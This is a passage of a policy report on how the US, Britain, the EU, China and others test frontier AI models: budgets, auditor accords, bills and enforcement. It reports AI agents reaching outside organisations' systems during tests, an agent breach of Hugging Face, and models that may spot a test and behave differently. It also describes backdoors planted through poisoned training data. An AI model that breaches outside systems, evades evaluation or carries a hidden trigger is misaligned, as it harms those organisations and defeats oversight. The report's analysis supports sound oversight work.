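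The evidence supports describing what happened to these models in June and July as "de facto licensing". Their developers needed the government's agreement in practice, and one developer needed it by law for foreign users. It is less clear whether the United States now has a licensing system. Both cases came before the framework was finished, and outsiders can't tell whether it made such interventions routine or replaced them with something more predictable.

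### Binding review or none

Some critics think the order is too weak. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a safety rule's main job is to bind developers that don't want to be bound, which a voluntary system can't do. In the spring, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States). The article concedes that a model, unlike a drug with a fixed formula, behaves differently after further training or with new tools. But it considers hacking a good place to start, since a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't.

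This is true of one flaw and one attempt. A binding rule would also have to set a token budget and a number of attempts, and update both often. It would leave out biological weapons, for which the article accepts that tests are more disputed.

Others oppose any compulsory review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that voluntary testing by CAISI was enough, and that developers could share models with new abilities a few weeks before release without a new law. It warned that any government power to stop a release would eventually become a political tool. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* saw the order as preparation for a licensing regime. He added that even most employees of AI companies wouldn't know the rules, because they have no security clearance.

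The events of June support the institute's fear more than its remedy. Commerce privately used a broad power against a company already in a dispute with the administration. But the company, Anthropic, had been sharing models with CAISI since 2024, and government testers had attacked Fable's safeguards before launch. This voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic when officials changed their minds three days after the release.

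Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Under Conner's similar but more detailed proposal, Congress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, defend it in court if the developer sued, and accept that Congress could overrule it. Under such a law, Commerce might still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, but it would have had to show a judge the evidence if challenged.

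## Money, staff, independence and legal footing

A law that let the government block a release would need a testing body whose findings could stand up in court. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it has a small budget, no permanent director and no statute defining its duties. In September 2026 the White House and six companies agreed instead that each company would hire an outside auditor to check its safety controls.

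### What a testing body needs

Computing can be the cheap part of a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost about $168 each, but building the range took months of work by people who know how real companies get hacked. Trials with volunteers cost far more. At an assumed $25 an hour, the 134,000 hours of laboratory time for a larger version of Active Site's trial would cost about $3.4 million before materials and supervision.

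Most of the money therefore goes on staff, and qualified staff are scarce. People who write classified tests need a security clearance and must understand AI as well as weapons or hacking. AI companies can pay them much more than a government can.

The agency's head must be able to give a company or a cabinet secretary bad news without losing the job. A statutory basis helps, because a new secretary can abolish an office that a predecessor created by instruction. A statute can also oblige developers to hand over their models.

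### CAISI's budget and staff

ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026, because it includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The British institute has almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. The loan helps for now but is a poor way to pay for permanent staff.

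Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but gives no headcount for either. If the British institute has less than six times the money, it has less than twice as much to spend per employee, so the difference is mainly in the number of people. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, CAISI's $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing, laboratories or contractors.

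Executive Order 14409 gave agencies new work, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for its clearinghouse for software flaws.

CAISI has still attracted good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and it did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Its team is also a third the size of UK AISI's, so it would probably find fewer flaws in any case.

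### Three heads between April and July

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of the company was part of the reason. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary.

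Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, has been CAISI's acting head since then. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November. Raman also runs NIST, so CAISI gets only part of his attention.

These changes coincided with the disputes over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, when CAISI most needed someone to speak for it. Burns's removal may also make recruitment harder in the longer term. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, and a candidate from a company that is out of favour now has reason to hesitate before joining.

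### The line to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

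In a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials may have been describing the same change. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to check because there may be no written record of who can alter or withhold a finding.

Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about hacking and biological weapons. They have some reason to worry, since Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

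Others think the change could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI's distance from the White House had protected its findings but also made them easy to ignore. Events in June support their view. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, this made little difference to the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks.

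CAISI could gain influence and lose independence at the same time if officials took its results more seriously but let fewer people see them. The public would notice only the loss of independence. That independence was already weak, because it depended on custom and the goodwill of a commerce secretary.

### The September accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

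1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
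4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 in two ways. It covers biological and chemical risks, for which the order names no tester. It also applies during training, so it covers models a company may never release. The accord includes language about unintended access because several signatories had reported agents accessing outside systems during tests.

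However, an audit of controls can't replace a test of the model. The accord's auditor must establish whether the company's controls work, and could truthfully approve excellent monitoring even if the model being monitored is far too dangerous to release.

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

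| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team; hire the outside auditor; announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The board review is the weakest of these promises, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting by that date. The deadline for hiring auditors is also awkward, since it falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire a firm on December 31 and meet every auditing deadline without ever receiving a report.

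### Who chooses the auditor, and what follows a bad report

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays for the audit. The published commitments don't specify the auditor's access. An auditor might get logs, staff interviews and a model without safeguards, or only written policies.

If the auditor finds a failure, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but there is no provision for stopping a release. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. A company that advertised an audit it never held might break ordinary laws against deceiving customers, but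 the penalty would be for the false claim, not for the missing safety work.

The same problem exists in financial auditing, where companies also choose and pay their auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the same clients. The accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

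Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to examine only a narrow set of controls, finds them satisfactory and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system. The problem is worse if the firm helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on audit quality.

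Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules favouring accredited firms. Another commentary asking for such rules, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also comes from the audit trade. It is open about its commercial interest, arguing that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap they describe is still real, and *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, likewise argues that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

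Auditing would be difficult even with accreditation. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai describes one new service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. A quarterly schedule is frequent for an audit, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and its successor within about three months in the autumn of 2026. Desai also warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers.

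### The proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would address the lack of accreditation. According to Transformer, it would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers would have to have a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, more than the British institute's budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

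Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the draft by July. Its provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, so the two have tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million (about a quarter of the British budget) and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. The bill would also make CAISI much harder for a future administration to abolish. Some legislators wanted a larger sum, but a House rule prevents bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Science Committee considered amendments to the bill in the last week of June.

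The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which, unlike CAISI, has its own weapons laboratories. A developer of advanced AI that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway. The bill has not become law.

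| Proposal | Who tests | Compulsory? | Who could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | No | The company | Signed September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Having an auditor is; following its advice is not | The company | Draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | No | The company | Considered by House committee, June 2026 |
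| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Yes | The government, if the developer refuses to take part | Introduced September 2025; not law |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ban developers from deploying a model if they don't take part in testing, but a company that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming result, unless Congress later passed something stronger. The government would, however, no longer rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

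*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, "a meaningful step forward". But it argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Suppose an auditor arrives in January to find out what a company knew about a model's hacking ability before its November release. If nobody saved the test logs, the auditor has to rely on what staff remember and are willing to admit.

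The Congressional Research Service lists another bill that would require evaluation before deployment, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which was still a proposal in July. As its title suggests, the bill is mainly about discrimination, so it would do little to support tests of weapons knowledge or hacking.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

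Some legislators have also discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, Defense or State. They argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in a leading industry's products. A move would replace that conflict with others, because the Defense Department is a large customer for AI and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

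### Red teams that attack the company

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose government-led exercises to test whether an outsider could secretly tamper with a model while a company is building it. Teams from the intelligence agencies would attack the company's computer systems, and private security firms would try to poison its models by slipping malicious material into the training data.

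Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model work badly, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, it could write sound code for everyone except one government contractor. Ordinary capability tests would probably miss the backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

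Banerjee and Aarne cite a poisoning experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They infer that a similar number might work on models of any size, although the experiment did not include models as large as today's frontier systems.

A simple calculation shows why inspection alone is a weak defence. Suppose a company trains on a billion documents, 250 of them malicious, and inspects a million at random. On average its sample will contain 0.25 malicious documents, so the chance of finding at least one is

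1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

The inspectors would also have to recognise the document as malicious when they saw it.

A red team knows what it planted, so it can measure how much a company's auditors miss. If it poisons a test model with 20 backdoors and the auditors find five, the company learns that its checks missed three-quarters of them. The company can't get that figure from real attacks, because it never hears about the ones that go unnoticed.

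Companies might not want the intelligence agencies in their networks, where the agencies could also see trade secrets and customers' data. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which systems the red team may attack and what it may keep. NSPM-11 already calls for the government to help willing companies protect their AI, so such an exercise might not need a new law. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend voluntary NIST security standards and a centre where developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. A company could use the standards to prepare for an exercise, and the centre could share the red team's findings with other developers.

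## How other governments organise testing

CAISI has capable testers but little money and no statutory basis. Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger staff but also lacks a statutory basis. The European Union has given its regulator a legal right to demand access to a model, including its weights, though by early December 2026 the regulator hadn't announced a test under that power. China requires companies to test AI services, mostly for political and social harms, before opening them to the public.

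| | Who tests | By what right | Main risks | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Weapons, hacking, weak safeguards, loss of control | None |
| European Union | Developers first; the AI Office and its contractors can follow | The AI Act | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, wider social risks | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
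| China | The company or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator | Rules on public AI services | Political content, discrimination, commercial and personal rights | A public service needs approval before launch |

### Britain's institute inside a ministry

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has almost six times CAISI's budget. It has separate teams for chemistry and biology, for hacking and autonomous behaviour, and for criminal misuse. Other teams attack safeguards, study how to align and control models, or improve testing methods.

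The institute also buys tests from outside. In 2024 its parent ministry, DSIT, advertised a contract worth an estimated £950,000 to develop the institute's chemistry and biology evaluations, and required all the biological work to be based on peaceful applications. A notice from UK AISI (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for external evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run.

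The British institute's main link to the security services is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The centre reviewed the design of the Zero Energy cyber range. The institute also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, and its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. In Britain, a civilian institute runs the tests and publishes the results with advice from the intelligence service, whereas in the United States the director of the intelligence service decides which models the government reviews.

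UK AISI depends on companies' consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: an overseer must be able to observe what the other party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. UK AISI meets the first condition when a developer cooperates, and it can ask for explanations, but it can't impose consequences. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models at Washington's request, no British law let the institute insist.

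The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Britain still had no such law in November 2026, when a House of Commons committee published a list of regulatory gaps.

Developers now show the institute prototypes and unfinished defences partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If a law made a company fear a ban, the company might hand over only what the law required. But this kind of cooperation failed in September for reasons unrelated to the institute's conduct. A narrow legal duty to supply a model before its British release would have covered that case without giving the institute any power to block releases.

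### Inspect, the institute's test software

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Anyone can download and change it, and other governments, developers and non-profits use it. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

- a dataset, which holds the questions or tasks and usually the correct answers;
- a solver, which sets how the model works on them, including its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts;
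- a scorer, which marks the result.

In a hacking test, for instance, the dataset contains the challenges. The solver gives the model a command line inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its actions can't affect other systems. The scorer checks whether the model found the hidden flag. To test another model, the tester changes one setting and reruns the test. Inspect also logs each message and action, which reviewers need to find out whether a model cheated.

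Sharing the Inspect software saves work and removes one source of disagreement between laboratories. The test questions can stay secret because they are separate from the program that runs them. But two teams that use Inspect can still get different scores if they choose different token limits or instructions, and a fault in the software would affect everyone's results in the same way.

### What the EU requires of developers

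The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the European Commission share enforcement. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to carry out and document adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building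 such a model, so it should hear about the model before release.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta hasn't, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The European Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

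The developer therefore runs the first tests and reports on itself. Three non-profits complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Act gives the AI Office the legal power to verify them, but the office also needs enough people who can run the tests.

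### The AI Office's power to test

The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to act. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model only if the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the second kind of investigation by sending the office a formal alert. Its members can also carry out evaluations for the Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel.

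In July 2026, the European Commission defined the access it can request. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This is much more than CAISI usually gets, which is a model with reduced safeguards.

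Two smaller provisions guard against ways that tests can fail. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection. Without one, a developer could make a long agent test impossible by responding slowly. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity.

Rost doubts that access can solve the deepest problem, which is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Even an overseer with the weights and training logs, he argues, can't be sure what such a model would do in use. That is true, but an overseer with the weights can fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity, which catches more than asking it questions alone.

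The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice, whereas under the White House accord the developer chooses the experts. Suitable experts will be hard to find. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin, and the most experienced testers are likely to have worked for a developer recently.

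### Contractors for each risk

The AI Office has hired outside firms to prepare its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how society uses AI. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

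*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the three-year weapons project. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the group, whose partners include SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. They will hold workshops with the office to describe paths to harm and set thresholds, build tests for those scenarios, and then red-team models to see how much they would help an attacker. Technopolis Group leads similar work on sociotechnical risks.

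This order of work is sensible, because testers who fix the threshold first can't adjust it to suit the result. The budget is small, though. If the tender is split equally, each lot gets about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, and one large laboratory trial with novices would cost more than the full €1.5 million.

SecureBio (2026) describes its EU contract as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI. If both governments use similar tests, they can compare results easily, but their tests may also miss the same risks. Agreement between US and EU results would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

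### Fines and recalls

Developers do not need the EU's permission to release a model. The European Commission acts after release, or earlier if it learns of a problem. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it to require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For an open-weight model, a recall could only stop official distribution in Europe.

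The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and initial evidence that the company broke the Act. A European order would therefore need more justification than the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June. But requiring evidence of a breach could delay the Commission if a company had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model.

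The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could ruin a start-up. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

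### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's obligations for providers took effect on August 2, 2026. By then, the AI Office had spent a year in technical discussions with developers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such discussions its "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went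 to dozens of companies.

The office then turned to two incidents from the summer: the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and tests in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for such companies to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a possible recall over particular incidents.

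In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and usage monitoring. The EU AI Office had found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the office sent more questions, which according to Uuk asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

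By December 6 the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, since it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that these incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, Europe has much the same gap for internal models as the United States.

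Staffing may limit the AI Office even where the law is clear. Christoph calls the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. So far, its public enforcement has consisted of asking questions, which UK AISI can do without a statute. But companies that refuse to answer the AI Office or mislead it can be fined, and an unsatisfactory answer can lead to a compulsory test.

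### China's tests before launch

China's rules apply to the service rather than the underlying model. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the Chinese public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general chatbots. The company tests the system itself or hires someone else to, then sends the results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials also question the system themselves before the regulator decides.

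A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets the pass marks, and a national standard on similar lines took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies also have to check their training data. The tests of the finished system work like this:

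1. The company writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks.
2. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the system, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It keeps at least 500 questions that the system should refuse, and the system must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.
4. It keeps at least 500 questions that the system should answer, and the system may refuse no more than 5%.

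The last step is a good idea that other governments could borrow, since it stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. Because the pass marks are fixed, a company also knows in advance what it has to achieve, which it doesn't under the secret American framework. But each company writes its own questions, so a score of 92% for one chatbot can't be compared with 95% for another. A system can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if those answers are insults but not if they are instructions for making nerve gas.

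These tests largely leave out weapons and loss of control. Under TC260-003, companies should pay attention to malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but the document sets no test or pass mark for any of them. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally. No published filing rule required Z.ai to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

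In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed body, published results from testing a range of models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory has no authority over model releases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for red-teaming and tests of dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Under its proposal, developers would set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to limit a system, roll it back or shut it down.

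The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led that study for the World Internet Conference, so the proposal has support close to the Chinese establishment, although the study disclaims any official position. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its third leader, also chairs the EU's scientific panel. The study assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near-misses.

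### Smaller institutes in Asia, Canada and Australia

Japan's institute belongs to a government information technology agency. It has written guides for companies on evaluation and red-teaming, and it tests models itself, for example in its work on GLM-5.3's attack code. South Korea's is part of a state electronics research institute and has tested a language model from the Korean company Kakao. A South Korean law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks.

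Singapore concentrates on languages and cultures that American developers test less. In late 2024 its media regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge on bias across nine countries and languages, in person and online. Kennedy and colleagues report that the challenge produced data for new benchmarks. Testing in more languages matters for safeguards as well as fairness, because a filter that works in English may miss the same request in Malay.

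Canada's institute, also abbreviated CAISI, mostly funds research. Australia announced an institute in November 2025, but had already taken part in international tests through researchers from Data61, the digital arm of its national science agency. India's institute works through universities and other partners on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection, so it does little of the testing for dangerous abilities that UK AISI focuses on.

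None of these institutes can block a release. Most also lack regular access to unreleased American models, so they gain the most from working together.

### The international network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links many of these bodies. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it began in November 2024. UK AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not on the list. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation, which is narrower than safety as a whole and easier for the current US administration to support.

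Members have held three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, answers that stray from a supplied text, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks |
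| July 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | Several | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking |

In the first exercise, a pilot, institutes compared results from the same model to see how small differences in method changed them. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the second tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and a language model judge the answers. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, but so did the language model's reliability as a judge. Literal translations also failed when a prompt depended on local customs or laws.

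An unreliable judge can make a model's safety appear to differ between languages when it does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu. In English the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, so it reports an unsafe rate of 11.3%. In Telugu it catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%, so it reports 16%. A government that saw only these totals would conclude that the model was less safe in Telugu. Human speakers of each language have to mark a sample of the answers and measure the judge's errors to avoid this mistake.

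The third exercise dealt with agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says Britain, Singapore and Japan led it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. Its staff therefore had some practical experience a year before the office gained legal powers. AISI describes the aim as improving testing methods, and the results shouldn't be read as a ranking of models.

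Agents are harder to test consistently because an early choice affects every later step. Two institutes can get different scores even with identical settings. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of 40 tasks and each institute runs every task once, their scores could differ by up to about 22 percentage points through chance alone (the 95% range). Running each task five times would cut this to about ten points, at five times the cost. Different tools, time limits or versions of the model would add to the gap. An institute whose score differs from a developer's therefore has to rule out these causes before it can conclude that either test was flawed.

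The American role has shrunk since the network began. The United States hosted the first meeting and helped lead the first exercise, but it isn't on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. It may still have taken part, because Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participating countries. In December 2025 CAISI hosted a members' meeting in San Diego, after which Britain became the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

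NIST said in February 2026 that the consensus at San Diego reflected much of CAISI's own work on automated tests, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. American experts can therefore still shape the shared methods. Each member has to arrange its own access to unreleased models with the developers.
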